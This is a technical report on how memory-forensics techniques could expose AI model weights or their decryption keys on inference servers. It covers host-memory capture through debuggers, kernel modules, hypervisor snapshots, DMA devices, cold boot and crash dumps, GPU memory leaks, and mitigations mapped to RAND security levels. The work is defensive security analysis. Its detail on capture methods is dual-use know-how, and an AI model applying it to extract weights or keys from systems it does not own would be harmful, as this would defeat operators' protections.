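# Memory forensics as a threat model for AI model weights on inference servers

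## Background: what an inference server keeps in memory, and what memory forensics does

Memory forensics is a branch of digital investigation in which an investigator copies the working memory of a computer that is running, or was running until a moment ago, and searches the copy for evidence such as active programs, open files, passwords and encryption keys. A server that answers users' requests with a large AI model has to hold the model in memory, so someone who could use these techniques on the server might obtain the model, or the key that unlocks an encrypted copy of it. A server's exposure depends on where in the machine the model sits, how big it is and who can read that part of the memory.

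A thief would want the model's weights, the learned numbers that, together with the architecture (the arrangement of mathematical operations), make up the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) focuses on weights because they condense all the computing power, data and research that went into training. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Inference, or running a trained model to produce answers, is cheap by comparison. RAND put it at under half a cent per thousand tokens (words or pieces of words). The thief would also need the architecture, but might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights. Once the thief has both, the developer has no way to monitor or restrict how the model is used.

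### The parts of a server

An inference server is an ordinary computer with GPUs or other accelerators added to do the heavy arithmetic. Its CPU, the general-purpose processor, runs the operating system and uses host memory. The accelerators have their own memory. In data-centre GPUs this is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package as the processor, as Guo and Tomlinson (2026) describe in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST. The server therefore has at least two separate memories, and copying one does not copy the other.

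A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which allocates memory and keeps processes apart. *A Survey of Main Memory Acquisition and Analysis Techniques* (Vömel and Freiling, 2011) describes how this separation works on Windows, and other modern systems use the same principle. Each process sees only its own "virtual" addresses, which the hardware translates into physical locations using tables that the kernel maintains. A process cannot reach another's memory unless the two explicitly share some. The kernel has no such restriction, so an attacker who controls it can reach far more memory than one who controls an unprivileged process.

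Cloud providers often divide one physical machine into several virtual machines, each with its own kernel. The hypervisor, the software that runs these virtual machines, can normally read all of their memory. A company that rents one is therefore trusting the provider's hypervisor and administrators, as well as the isolation between tenants. Guo and Tomlinson list "breakout", in which a malicious tenant escapes from a virtual machine and reaches the host or neighbouring memory, among the threats to AI data centres.

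Direct memory access (DMA) lets devices such as network cards, disks and GPUs read and write host memory without going through the CPU. Servers depend on this for speed, because a CPU that had to copy every byte itself would have little capacity for other work. DMA also means that a device can sometimes read memory that an ordinary process could not. Investigators noticed this early, and Vömel and Freiling describe add-in cards that researchers built to copy a computer's memory by DMA.

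### From encrypted file to GPU memory

Before a server starts, the weights are stored as one or more files. A careful operator encrypts them and puts the key in a key-management service (KMS), a separate system that holds keys and controls who may use them. When the server starts, a loading process proves its identity to the KMS and obtains what it needs to decrypt the weights. In the simplest arrangement, it reads the encrypted file, decrypts it, and writes the plaintext weights to host memory. The weights are then copied to GPU memory, usually by direct memory access (DMA), and stay there for as long as the server offers that model. Whether a copy also remains in host memory depends on the software.

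Some designs prevent the host's ordinary operating system from reading the weights in plaintext on their way to the accelerator. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) describes two for accelerators with suitable hardware. In one, the host passes along encrypted data that only the accelerator can decrypt. In the other, a protected environment on the CPU decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again before they go to the accelerator. Both designs leave plaintext in the accelerator's private memory. Engineers can remove most of the exposure in host memory, but exposure at the GPU is much harder to remove.

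The processor needs the actual values of the weights because, at each layer of a neural network, it multiplies a list of input numbers by a large table of weights. Ordinary encryption turns those values into what looks like random noise, and multiplying by that gives a meaningless answer. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

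The server also can't decrypt the weights once, use them briefly and wipe them, because a language model writes its answer one token at a time. Guo and Tomlinson note that producing a single token often means loading the model's parameters from memory again, along with the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. A busy server therefore reads its weights all day. Some hardware encrypts data as it leaves the processor for the memory chips and decrypts it on return. This defends against a person tapping the memory, but the calculation still runs on unencrypted numbers. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, therefore ask for tamper protection around both the computing cores and the accelerator memory, because data exists unencrypted in both during computation.

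### A terabyte and thirty-two bytes

Pattern Labs and Anthropic put the largest models of mid-2025 at between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters. One trillion makes a convenient example. AI hardware has been moving from 32-bit numbers to 16-bit and increasingly 8-bit ones, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and at 8 bits each parameter takes one byte:

10¹² parameters × 1 byte = 10¹² bytes = 1 terabyte (TB).

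At 16 bits the same model takes 2 TB. Neither version fits on one GPU. If each GPU has 192 GB of memory, the 8-bit model needs at least six (1,000 ÷ 192 ≈ 5.2), and in practice more, because the key-value cache also needs room. A copy of one GPU's entire memory would therefore contain only part of the model.

A 256-bit encryption key takes up 32 bytes, roughly 31 billion times less than a terabyte of weights. Over a connection that carries one gigabit per second, the terabyte takes a little over two hours to transfer and the key takes about a quarter of a microsecond. RAND counted the size of frontier models as an advantage for the defender, since large transfers are easier to notice and block, and its stricter recommendations include hardware that caps how fast data can leave. A cap of one megabit per second would stretch the terabyte's transfer to about 93 days, but it would not protect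 the key, which would still take less than a millisecond. The experts RAND consulted disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and only slightly inconvenient, while others thought them ineffective and impossible to impose without severely harming legitimate use.

However, the 32-byte key contains no information about the model, so it is useful only to someone who also has the encrypted file. Stealing a model by way of its key therefore still requires someone to copy the terabyte file from storage, where it is unreadable without the key. An assessment of what a server's memory might expose has to include the storage system and every backup of the encrypted weights, which may belong to a different team with different practices.

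### Acquisition and analysis

Memory forensics consists of memory acquisition, which copies the memory into a memory image, and memory analysis, which works out what the image means. The image is a long run of unlabeled bytes. Data that a program treats as one continuous block may be scattered across it, because virtual addresses are translated to physical ones. The analyst has to rebuild processes, files and keys, largely from records that the operating system kept for its own use.

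Acquisition fails mostly for lack of access to the memory, while analysis fails mostly for lack of knowledge about how to find things in the image. The image itself can also be flawed. When a tool copies memory from inside a running computer, programs keep changing that memory, so the first and last pages copied come from different moments. Vömel and Freiling call an image "atomic" if it shows no signs of these changes. *A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* (2025) describes earlier accounts of the problem, from some fifteen years of papers, as anecdotal. Its experiments recorded every write the kernel made during an acquisition to count the inconsistencies.

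Investigators' standard procedure was once to cut the power, copy the hard disks and study the copies. Osborne, in a review for Australia's Defence Science and Technology Organisation, dates the rise of memory forensics to a challenge that the Digital Forensics Research Workshop issued in 2005. Vömel and Freiling give practical reasons for the change. Some malicious software existed only in memory and was lost when the power was cut. Shutting down a company's server could be expensive, and the machine might not restart cleanly. People had also begun to encrypt their disks, and recovering the key from memory might be the only way to read a copy.

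Encrypted model weights raise the same problem as encrypted disks. An encrypted disk is a different target when the machine is running than when it is switched off, because a running machine needs the key. Encrypting a weights file protects it while the server is off, but doesn't establish that the weights are protected while the server is running.

### Investigators, attackers and threat models

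An investigator normally works with permission. In *Guide to Integrating Forensic Techniques into Incident Response*, Grance, Chevalier and colleagues (2006) tell readers to apply forensic practices only after consulting management and legal counsel. Permission usually brings help, such as passwords, a key to the server room, and staff who know how the machine is set up. Some methods rely on preparation before an incident. Vömel and Freiling report that the designers of one early DMA capture card intended owners to install it beforehand in servers that were likely targets, rather than have responders carry it to an incident.

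Unlike a forensic investigator, an attacker has to gain access to the server, avoid notice while copying its memory, and then get the data out of the building or across the network. But the attacker does not have to show a court that the memory image is a faithful record of the whole machine.

In memory forensics, the attacker is usually already on the machine and trying to hide. *UEFI Memory Forensics* (2025) warns that malware can interfere with a capture and supply forged data, and concludes that no purely software-based method can guarantee a reliable capture. On an inference server, the attacker is the one capturing memory, and the legitimate operator is trying to keep its contents secret. So when a researcher with full administrator rights recovers a model from a machine in their own lab, the result is good evidence of what was in memory but weak evidence of how hard it would be for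 an outsider to get those rights on someone else's server.

In this report, a threat model specifies the asset, the attacker's access, and the protection between them. In one threat model, the asset is the weights in GPU memory, the attacker controls the hypervisor, and the memory is not encrypted. In another, the asset is the decryption key in host memory, the attacker is a technician who can open the case, and the host memory is encrypted. Findings about the first may have little bearing on the second.

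A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area whose contents the surrounding operating system and hypervisor cannot read. Attestation is a signed hardware report of which device and software are running. A remote party can check this report before, for example, releasing the keys that decrypt a model, as NVIDIA describes. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE that has passed such a check.

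### RAND's attackers and security levels

People tend to leave the middle term, the attacker's access, vague. RAND's 2024 report gave the field a common scale for it. The report draws on published sources and interviews with 32 experts to list 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting at weights, in nine categories that range from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery and military takeover. It included a vector if there was evidence of real-world use, if several experts said it had been used out of public view, or if most of the experts who commented considered it new but likely.

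Memory forensics is better understood as something an attacker does after one of the 38 attack vectors has worked, and is not itself one of them. An attacker could reach that point by running unauthorised code on the server, escalating the privileges of a stolen account, gaining direct physical access, or defeating the hardware's physical security.

RAND then asked experts how feasible each vector was for five classes of attacker, which it calls operational capacities (OC1 to OC5), and defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) to match. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reprint the definitions in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report:

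| Attacker class | Roughly comparable to | Time and budget for one operation | Level meant to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days, up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable professional | Several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider with fewer resources but significant access | Several months, up to $1 million | SL3 |
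| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 specialists with state resources | A year, up to $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 specialists with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years, up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels are cumulative. SL2 calls for keeping all keys in a key-management system. SL3 addresses insider threats, so it narrows the software interfaces through which even authorised staff can access the weights. SL4 adds confidential computing "when available". RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step for protecting weights, though RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production in mid-2024. SL5 adds, among many other measures, a completely isolated network for storing weights. It is defined more cautiously than the other levels, as a system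 that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most OC5 operations.

The feasibility scores deserve some caution because they are averages of expert opinion, and the experts agreed much more about the weaker attackers than about OC4 and OC5. They also disagreed widely about physical access and side channels (leaks through, for example, timing or electrical emissions), both of which matter a good deal for memory. The scores assume that the victim is an average technology company with SL1 protections, except where the attack by definition targets a particular defence, so they do not give the odds of success against a hardened server.

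Later work has extended this framework. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply it to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how behind AI progress. They list 44 vectors, most of them from the 2024 report, and rename the original levels WSL1 to WSL5 (for "weight security level") to avoid confusion with their own. Thiergart and colleagues, writing for a cross-industry group called the SL5 Task Force, keep RAND's description of the most capable attacker and have written a preliminary draft of a detailed SL5 standard. They also point out that the threat models of current commercial AI accelerators exclude physical attacks.

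In 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5, the top level, was "currently not possible". RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, presents a design for SL5 facilities that operators could build now with proven technologies. The earlier assessment was largely about defending internet-connected systems with off-the-shelf products, whereas the new design accepts limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. A company that serves a model to the public over the internet from rented GPUs is not running that kind of facility and still cannot reach SL5.

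## Host memory: what access each capture method needs

Each method of copying host memory requires a particular kind of access to the machine. Depending on the method, that may be an ordinary user account, administrator rights, control of the hypervisor, a device with DMA, or physical possession of the hardware. Servers also write parts of their memory to disk, and anyone who can read the disk can read those copies.

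*I Guess it is Correct* (Rzepka, Mader and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 31 practitioners on how often they use each method, from 1 (never) to 7 (always). Software running on the target machine had a median score of 6, and capture through a hypervisor had 5. DMA and cold booting (restarting a machine to read what its memory chips still hold) each had 1, and most respondents had never used either. The reasons practitioners gave for not capturing memory at all were that the machine might crash, that it had too much memory, and that they lacked administrator rights.

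An attacker would face the same obstacles, though capture software may crash machines less often than practitioners fear. Rzepka and colleagues know of no study that measured how often this happens, and a recent test of such tools found no instability.

### The same user account

Operating systems separate processes largely by user account. On Linux, a process can traditionally examine the memory of other processes running under the same account, because debuggers work that way. *Yama*, a page in the Linux kernel documentation, calls this a "particularly troubling weakness", since an attacker who compromises someone's chat program could then extract credentials from their browser. Similarly, an attacker who compromises a logging or monitoring program on an inference server could read the memory of the program serving the model if both run under the same account.

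Investigators copy a single process's memory when they don't need the whole machine's, because the copy is smaller and takes less time to make. It contains whatever that process has in host memory, including any weights or keys it has not yet erased. It leaves out the memory of the kernel and of other users' processes.

The simplest control is to give each service its own account. Yama, an optional Linux security module, adds four levels of restriction on attaching to another process as a debugger:

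- Level 0 keeps the traditional rule.
- Level 1 lets a process attach only to its own descendants, or to a process that has named it as its debugger.
- Level 2 reserves attaching for administrators.
- Level 3 forbids it altogether, and nobody can then change the setting on the running system.

A program can also mark its own memory as off limits to other programs. The program that holds a user's remote-login keys does this, but many others don't. Levels 2 and 3 should cause an inference operator little inconvenience, since engineers can do most of their debugging on machines that don't hold the real weights.

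### Administrator and kernel rights

Most capture software uses a kernel module, which is code that runs with the kernel's own rights and which an administrator can normally load. Rzepka, Ottmann and Freiling say this method is popular because it is available, while other methods can give more consistent images but often aren't an option. A kernel-level copy can include every process, the kernel's own records and any files the system has cached in memory. It does not include GPU memory or, if the software runs inside a virtual machine, anything outside that virtual machine.

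Kernel lockdown is a Linux feature that limits administrators' access to the kernel. According to the Linux manual page *kernel_lockdown(7)*, it was added in version 5.4 and aims to prevent both changes to the running kernel and access to secrets in kernel memory. With lockdown on, the kernel loads only modules that have a valid signature or pass a separate integrity check. A capture module must meet one of these conditions, so an assessment should cover who controls the signing keys.

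Lockdown has two modes. Integrity mode blocks changes to the kernel, and confidentiality mode also limits reading its memory, as Linux Magazine's *Securing the Linux kernel with lockdown mode* explains. Only confidentiality mode is much use for keeping secrets. The Linux kernel's configuration text also offers a default of "None", so an operator needs to check the setting on each server.

Lockdown gives weights limited protection. Weights usually pass through the memory of an ordinary process, and often the key does too, but the restrictions listed in the manual concern the kernel and hardware devices and do not mention debugging ordinary processes. Yama's level 3 is closer to what an operator needs to protect process memory. Neither feature fully protects against a hostile administrator, because whoever controls how the machine starts also controls whether these settings apply.

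Many companies have also installed capture software themselves. Endpoint detection and response (EDR) products watch a company's computers for signs of intrusion, and some can copy memory on request. Rzepka, Mader and colleagues recommend trying such a product first where one is present, which is sensible for incident response. But whoever runs the EDR console may be able to copy an inference server's memory without logging in to the server, so an operator should count those people among the server's administrators.

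### Correctness, atomicity and integrity

Since memory usually changes during a capture, images vary in quality. Vömel and Freiling (2012), in *Correctness, Atomicity, and Integrity*, set out three criteria for judging an image. Ottmann, Breitinger and Freiling (2025), in *Defining Atomicity (and Integrity) for Snapshots of Storage in Forensic Computing*, explain them as follows:

- **Correctness:** the image contains every region of memory, each with exactly the value it had when the tool copied it.
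- **Atomicity:** the image is consistent with cause and effect. If it contains one change, it also contains any earlier change that could have influenced it.
- **Integrity:** a region did not change between the start of the capture and the moment the tool copied it.

An image can meet the first criterion and fail the other two. Operating systems divide memory into pages, commonly 4 kilobytes each, and most tools copy the pages in ascending order. Suppose a program keeps a customer record on page 8 and a note of its location on page 2. After the tool copies pages 1 and 2, the program moves the record to page 1, updates the note and reuses page 8 for a log. The tool then copies page 8, which now holds the log.

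| | Page 1 | Page 2 | Page 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory when the capture starts | Empty | "Record is on page 8" | Customer record |
| Memory when the capture ends | Customer record | "Record is on page 1" | Log |
| Image | Empty | "Record is on page 8" | Log |

The tool copied all three pages accurately, so the image is correct, but it's missing the record, which was in memory the whole time. An analyst who follows the note finds a log instead. The image isn't atomic, because it contains the last of the program's changes but not the two before it. It also lacks integrity, because page 8 changed after the capture began and before the tool copied it.

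The same thing can happen to the tables that translate virtual addresses into physical ones. Investigators call this page smearing, and it can lead an analyst to assign a page to the wrong process. Ottmann and colleagues cite earlier work that found smearing common on busy machines and on those with more than 8 GB of memory.

*A Comprehensive Quantification of Inconsistencies in Memory Dumps* reports that, on idle machines with 4 GiB of memory, up to 14.6% of the kernel's pointers (stored addresses of other data) were inconsistent on Linux and up to 26.7% on Windows. These are upper bounds, since the method could mistake an ordinary number for a pointer. The capture also changes memory. In a separate test on Linux, the kernel wrote 38 GiB of data while a kernel module copied 4 GiB of memory, and 68 GiB when the copying program ran as an ordinary process. The researchers expect worse results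 on machines with more memory, because related pages can lie further apart and the tool then copies them further apart in time. A server with a terabyte of host memory has more than 200 times as much as the test machines.

Practitioners seldom check for this. In the 2026 survey, more than half said they had never noticed implausible information in an image, which Rzepka, Mader and colleagues find hard to believe because inconsistencies are so common. When asked how they verify an image, respondents most often said, in effect, that they assume it is correct.

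A memory image that is too inconsistent to be good evidence in court can still expose secrets. Inference does not change the weights, so a page of them has the same contents throughout the capture. Inconsistency instead damages the records that show which pages belong together. A 32-byte key usually fits within one page, which tools copy as a unit. Inconsistency may slow a thief's analysis, but it is not a reliable defence.

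### Control of the hypervisor

A hypervisor can avoid most of these problems by pausing a virtual machine while it copies the memory, so that nothing inside changes during the copy. Gruhn and Freiling (2016) tested 12 capture tools, and the methods that froze the machine gave the most atomic images. Investigators also like this method because they don't have to install anything in the virtual machine or have an account on it. Rzepka, Mader and colleagues put a hypervisor snapshot first in their decision guide for any virtual machine that is still running.

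A cloud provider's administrators can pause any ordinary virtual machine they host and capture everything in its host memory, from the kernel to the loading process that decrypts the weights. One survey respondent, describing a ransomware attack, said that a paused virtual machine would be ideal but called the idea "wishful thinking".

The customer's Yama and lockdown settings don't prevent capture through the hypervisor, because both are part of the guest's kernel. The provider has to limit hypervisor rights to a few people, require approval by a second person, and keep a log of every snapshot and let customers inspect it. A customer can instead rent a whole physical machine and run its own hypervisor or none. That removes the provider's hypervisor from the threat model, but the provider's staff can still reach the hardware. Confidential virtual machines encrypt the guest's memory to keep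 the host from reading it.

### A device with direct memory access

Investigators turned to DMA because it bypasses the operating system, which an intruder may have altered. Some early capture cards also suspended the CPU while they worked, which in principle gave an atomic image. But in their 2011 survey, Vömel and Freiling report random crashes and inconsistent images from attempts to read memory by DMA through FireWire, an external connector then common on laptops. The quality of a DMA image therefore depends a lot on whether the device can stop the CPU.

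Without restrictions, a DMA device can read all of host memory, though only as raw physical pages. The input-output memory management unit (IOMMU) limits this access by checking the addresses that devices request, much as the CPU's translation tables limit what a process can reach. The operating system decides which pages each device may use, and the IOMMU should block access to the rest.

The 2019 Thunderclap study tested how well the IOMMU protects computers from malicious devices in practice. It assumed an attacker could connect a device through Thunderbolt, a fast external port found mainly on laptops, or through PCI Express (PCIe), the internal connection that servers use for GPUs and network cards. Of the systems studied, only macOS turned the IOMMU on by default, according to *Struck by a Thunderbolt* (2019), a summary by Theodore Markettos and colleagues on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper.

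Even with the IOMMU turned on, the researchers' imitation network card could read data unrelated to its job, including the unencrypted contents of VPN traffic. It gained administrator-level control on macOS and FreeBSD, and on Linux the team could bypass the IOMMU completely.

The researchers had been working with vendors since 2016, and several fixes followed. Apple closed the specific route to administrator control on macOS. Microsoft made Windows 10 enable the IOMMU for Thunderbolt devices on new laptops, but at the time this protection did not extend to PCIe. Intel contributed changes to Linux 5.0 that enabled the IOMMU for Thunderbolt and disabled the feature behind the bypass. The study is seven years old, so its list of vulnerable systems is out of date. Its more lasting finding is that the protection an IOMMU provides depends on how the operating system configures it.

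An inference server needs DMA, so the operator should confirm that the IOMMU is on for PCIe devices as well as external ports, keep the kernel up to date, and control who can install or replace a card. Even a well-configured IOMMU has to let the GPU read the host memory from which it loads the weights, so the GPU has legitimate access to any weights stored there in plaintext.

### Physical possession

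Host memory is normally DRAM, which stores each bit as a small electrical charge. The charge leaks away, so the computer refreshes it many times a second. Most people assumed that DRAM lost its contents as soon as the power went off.

*Lest We Remember* (Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, 2008) showed that memory chips keep their contents for a short time after losing power. The team tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. At normal operating temperatures, the fastest lost its data completely in about 2.5 seconds and the slowest took an average of 35 seconds. Cold chips kept their contents for minutes or longer. With brief physical access to machines that were running or asleep, the team recovered the keys of several widely used disk-encryption products, including Microsoft's BitLocker and Apple's FileVault. Investigators also saw the value of cold booting, because it needs neither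 a password nor help from the operating system.

Newer memory leaves less time to recover data after shutdown. *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), by the firmware company 3mdeb, covers DDR4 and DDR5, the two most recent generations of standard computer memory. At room temperature, most modules were unlikely to hold any useful data after ten seconds without power. One module lost its data so slowly that 3mdeb recommends staying with a computer for two minutes after shutting it down. The company found no practical difference between the two generations, or between an orderly shutdown and a sudden loss of power.

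Those results are for consumer memory. Servers generally use error-correcting (ECC) memory, and their firmware has to overwrite all of it at start-up, because reading memory that has not been set to a known state would produce false errors. Halderman and colleagues noticed this in 2008, and 3mdeb found that it prevented useful measurements on a server board. This protection is accidental, and because it depends on the server's own firmware, it doesn't extend to modules that someone removes and reads in another machine. Locked racks, cameras and alarms on the server case have to guard against removal.

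*Dataplant* (2019), a study of security functions built into memory chips, sorts the defences against cold booting into memory reset, scrambling and encryption. The reset, specified by an industry body called the Trusted Computing Group, clears memory when the power goes off, or at the next start if the last shutdown was not clean. Scrambling mixes data with pseudo-random numbers on its way to the chips. Engineers introduced it mainly to reduce electrical noise, but it also made cold booting harder. In *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, however, Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017) recovered a disk-encryption key from a machine with scrambled DDR4 memory. They concluded that memory needs proper encryption, which server processors have since begun to offer.

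These studies recovered keys from laptops and desktop computers. None recovered anything the size of a large model, and a server in a guarded building is much harder to reach than a laptop in a café. For an inference server, cold booting mainly threatens the key, and the threat comes mainly from people who already work in the building.

### Copies that systems make themselves

All the methods so far need access to a machine while it is running or just after it stops. Operating systems and hypervisors also save memory to disk for purposes other than forensics, and those files can survive for months. If a machine is already off when investigators arrive, these files may be all that is left of its memory.

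A **crash dump** is a file that the operating system writes when it or a program fails, so that engineers can find the cause. Vömel and Freiling's 2011 survey describes how Windows stops normal activity before saving memory and the processor's registers, which most other methods miss. The dump is therefore atomic, meaning that memory does not change while it is being copied. A dump may cover all of memory, only the kernel, or a single program that crashed. If the program serving the model fails while it has weights in host memory, a full dump of that program will contain them, and it may also contain keys. Operators can disable dumps on production servers or limit them to less sensitive memory. On Linux, the setting a program uses to block debuggers can also stop the system from writing a dump of that program.

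**Swap**, called a page file on Windows, is disk space that the operating system uses when memory runs short. The system moves pages that programs have not used recently to swap and brings them back on demand. Investigators read swap because it may contain data that was no longer in memory at the time of capture, but they find only fragments because only some pages ever go to disk. An operator can turn swap off or encrypt it with a key that the machine discards at shutdown. Programs can also lock particular pages in memory, a common precaution for cryptographic keys.

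**Hibernation files** hold the system's working memory while a computer is in a deep sleep. They are consistent because the system freezes itself before writing them. A production server has little reason to hibernate, and Linux under lockdown blocks unencrypted hibernation.

A **virtual-machine snapshot** often includes the guest's memory as well as its disk. Administrators take snapshots before risky updates, and backup software may take them on a schedule. An administrator who takes one while a model is loading could accidentally save the plaintext weights. Anyone who can read the snapshot file can then see the same memory as someone who controlled the hypervisor at that moment.

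For all four, an attacker needs access to wherever the files end up rather than to the server. Crash dumps often go to a central collection system or to an outside vendor for diagnosis, and snapshots go to backup storage. The people who run those systems may have no rights on the inference server, and an assessment can easily overlook them. Turning off a dump or a snapshot is usually much easier than protecting every place it might be sent.

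### Access, visibility and control

The table applies to ordinary servers without memory encryption.

| Access | What its holder can see | What it leaves out | Ordinary control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same user account | Host memory of processes under that account | Kernel memory and other users' processes | Separate accounts; Yama; programs that refuse debugging |
| Administrator or kernel rights | Potentially all host memory of the machine or virtual machine | GPU memory; anything outside the virtual machine | Kernel lockdown in confidentiality mode; Yama level 3; few administrators |
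| Control of the hypervisor | All host memory of any guest, frozen at one moment | GPU memory | Restricted and logged hypervisor access; no control inside the guest is enough |
| Device with DMA | All host memory without an IOMMU; with one, the pages granted to the device | Processor registers; the meaning of the raw pages | IOMMU on for every device; control over who installs cards |
| Physical possession | Whatever the memory chips still hold after power loss | Data that has decayed or that firmware has overwritten | Locked hardware; memory clearing at start-up |
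| Disks, backups and crash reports | Memory that the system saved in dumps, swap, hibernation files or snapshots | Memory that never went to disk | Disabled dumps; encrypted swap; snapshots without memory, or encrypted ones |

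## GPU memory: what can be read and by whom

While a server is answering requests, the copy of the weights it is using is in GPU memory, which most of the capture methods in the previous section would miss. But an administrator may be able to read GPU memory through the software that controls the GPU, and researchers have found several times that one user of a shared GPU could read data another user had left in its memory.

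### Why a host image usually misses the weights

To use a GPU, a program asks the vendor's driver, the software that controls the device, to allocate GPU memory and copy data into it. The driver then does the operating system's job of deciding who may read that data, as *CUDA Leaks* (Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani, 2013) explains in its study of CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for running general programs on GPUs. The paper describes this as a weakness because many people had reviewed how operating systems keep processes apart, but hardly anyone outside NVIDIA could review its closed driver. NVIDIA has since published the source code of the driver's kernel part. The CUDA runtime and the GPU's firmware remain closed, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a study of NVIDIA's confidential computing by Gu, Valdez and colleagues.

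Capture tools and crash dumps copy the memory attached to the CPU. The tools normally skip address ranges that belong to devices such as GPUs, since reading them can crash the machine. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes how GPU memory also holds the tables that translate a GPU program's virtual addresses into physical locations. A host image therefore tends to lack both the data in GPU memory and the tables needed to locate it.

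An image of host memory can contain model weights even when the model runs on the GPU. Phones and many laptops have integrated GPUs, which use host memory. On servers, NVIDIA's "unified virtual memory" lets the CPU and GPU share one set of addresses, and the driver moves pages between the two memories as each processor needs them. When GPU memory fills up, the driver moves pages that programs haven't used recently back to host memory. The loading process may also have left a copy of the weights in host memory.

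GPU memory also contains little information about what its data means. In *Vulnerable GPU Memory Management*, Zhou, Diao and colleagues (2016) tried to recover pictures from it and found no record of where a picture began or how wide it was, so they had to infer both from the pixels. Weights present a similar problem, because the GPU holds long runs of numbers while the serving program keeps much of the information about which numbers form which layer in host memory. AI Psychiatry (AiP), a forensic system for recovering models, uses memory images from both the GPU and the host.

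An administrator may still be able to read GPU memory. Lin and colleagues count anyone with the kernel driver's powers as privileged on the GPU, and those powers include reading any part of its memory. Anyone who controls the kernel also controls the driver. Kernel lockdown therefore also helps protect GPU memory, because its checks on kernel modules cover the GPU driver.

Physical possession of the server helps an attacker less with GPU memory than with host memory, because a technician can't unplug HBM from the processor's package. Gu and colleagues say that opening the package to probe it is technically difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

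### Data left behind between users

An operating system ensures that a process reads zeros from newly allocated memory, not the previous owner's data. Zhou and colleagues point out that the GPUs of the time did not guarantee this. Clearing memory takes time, and Di Pietro and colleagues suspected that manufacturers had prioritized speed.

A GPU has several kinds of memory, so it matters which one leaks. The weights stay in global memory, which is large. Each group of cores also has registers, which hold the values it is currently calculating with, and a small, fast working memory, which CUDA calls "shared" and other platforms call "local". *LeftoverLocals*, a 2024 study by Tyler Sorensen and Heidy Khlaaf of the security firm Trail of Bits, is named after local memory. Sorensen and Khlaaf were the first of these researchers to test the problem on a large language model.

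| Study | Hardware that leaked | Access assumed | What leaked | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Di Pietro and colleagues | NVIDIA Tesla C2050 and GeForce GT 640 | A program on the same GPU, using ordinary CUDA calls | Test data, an encryption key and the text it protected | No patch by 2016, according to Zhou and colleagues |
| Zhou and colleagues | Two AMD cards and one NVIDIA card | An unprivileged account, or the next virtual machine to use the GPU | Parts of web pages, documents and pictures | None at publication |
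| Sorensen and Khlaaf | Several AMD, Apple and Qualcomm GPUs | A program on the same GPU while the victim is using it | A chatbot's replies and a small part of its weights | Fixes for some Apple and Qualcomm devices; an optional setting from AMD |

Di Pietro and colleagues found leaks in all three kinds of memory. In a realistic test, they ran their program beside one that was encrypting the opening of the *Divine Comedy* on the GPU. They counted an attempt as a success if it found the whole text or part of the key, and on average 30% of attempts succeeded on the GeForce and 12% on the Tesla. The leak through registers, which they reproduced only on the GeForce, exposed some global memory that the other program was still using. The cards are long obsolete, but the result is still a reason to be careful with software that handles decryption keys on a GPU, where the host's protections for keys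 don't apply.

Most of what Zhou and colleagues recovered came from desktop programs. They rebuilt 113 image fragments from a Chrome browser showing a Gmail inbox, and some fragments included the user's address and the names of senders. Their test with virtual machines is closer to an inference operator's situation. One virtual machine loaded 29 pictures into the GPU and shut down. A second virtual machine then started on the same GPU and recovered 25 of the pictures completely and two in part. The GPU had stayed powered because the physical machine never restarted.

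Someone who rents a cloud GPU therefore depends on the provider to clear its memory before the next customer arrives. Weights that were safe during the rental could be exposed afterwards, when the customer no longer controls the machine. It is worth asking a provider how and when it clears GPU memory.

### User data and weights

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested 11 devices and found the leak on GPUs from three vendors. Google told them it had also found the leak on some Imagination GPUs, and Imagination released a fix in December 2023. Sorensen and Khlaaf demonstrated the attack on a consumer AMD card running an open 7-billion-parameter model, after replacing one of the serving program's calculations with their own, more typical version. An ordinary program on the same card could then follow the victim's chat with only a few wrong, missing or repeated words.

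The leak was about 181 megabytes (MB) per query, of which roughly 80 MB was weights. Even at 5 bits per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model is more than 4 gigabytes (GB), so 80 MB is less than 2% of it. Sorensen and Khlaaf used the leaked weights only to identify the model. They could then get the rest of the weights from the public copy and use them to work out the replies.

The demonstration therefore depends on the model already being public. The attack seriously breaches the chat user's privacy, but it gives the attacker no weights that they couldn't have downloaded. A proprietary model would have no public copy to match the leaked fragments against, and the fragments were far too small to rebuild the model alone. Although LeftoverLocals is good evidence that GPUs can leak data between users, it does little to show that anyone could steal a large proprietary model this way.

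Data left in global memory would be more worrying for weights. In February 2025, AMD disclosed a flaw that could let a malicious process read global memory that Linux drivers had failed to clear. According to AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, drivers in the Linux kernel have had the fix since version 6.10. The flaw did not affect AMD's Instinct cards for AI data centres, from the MI100 to the MI300X.

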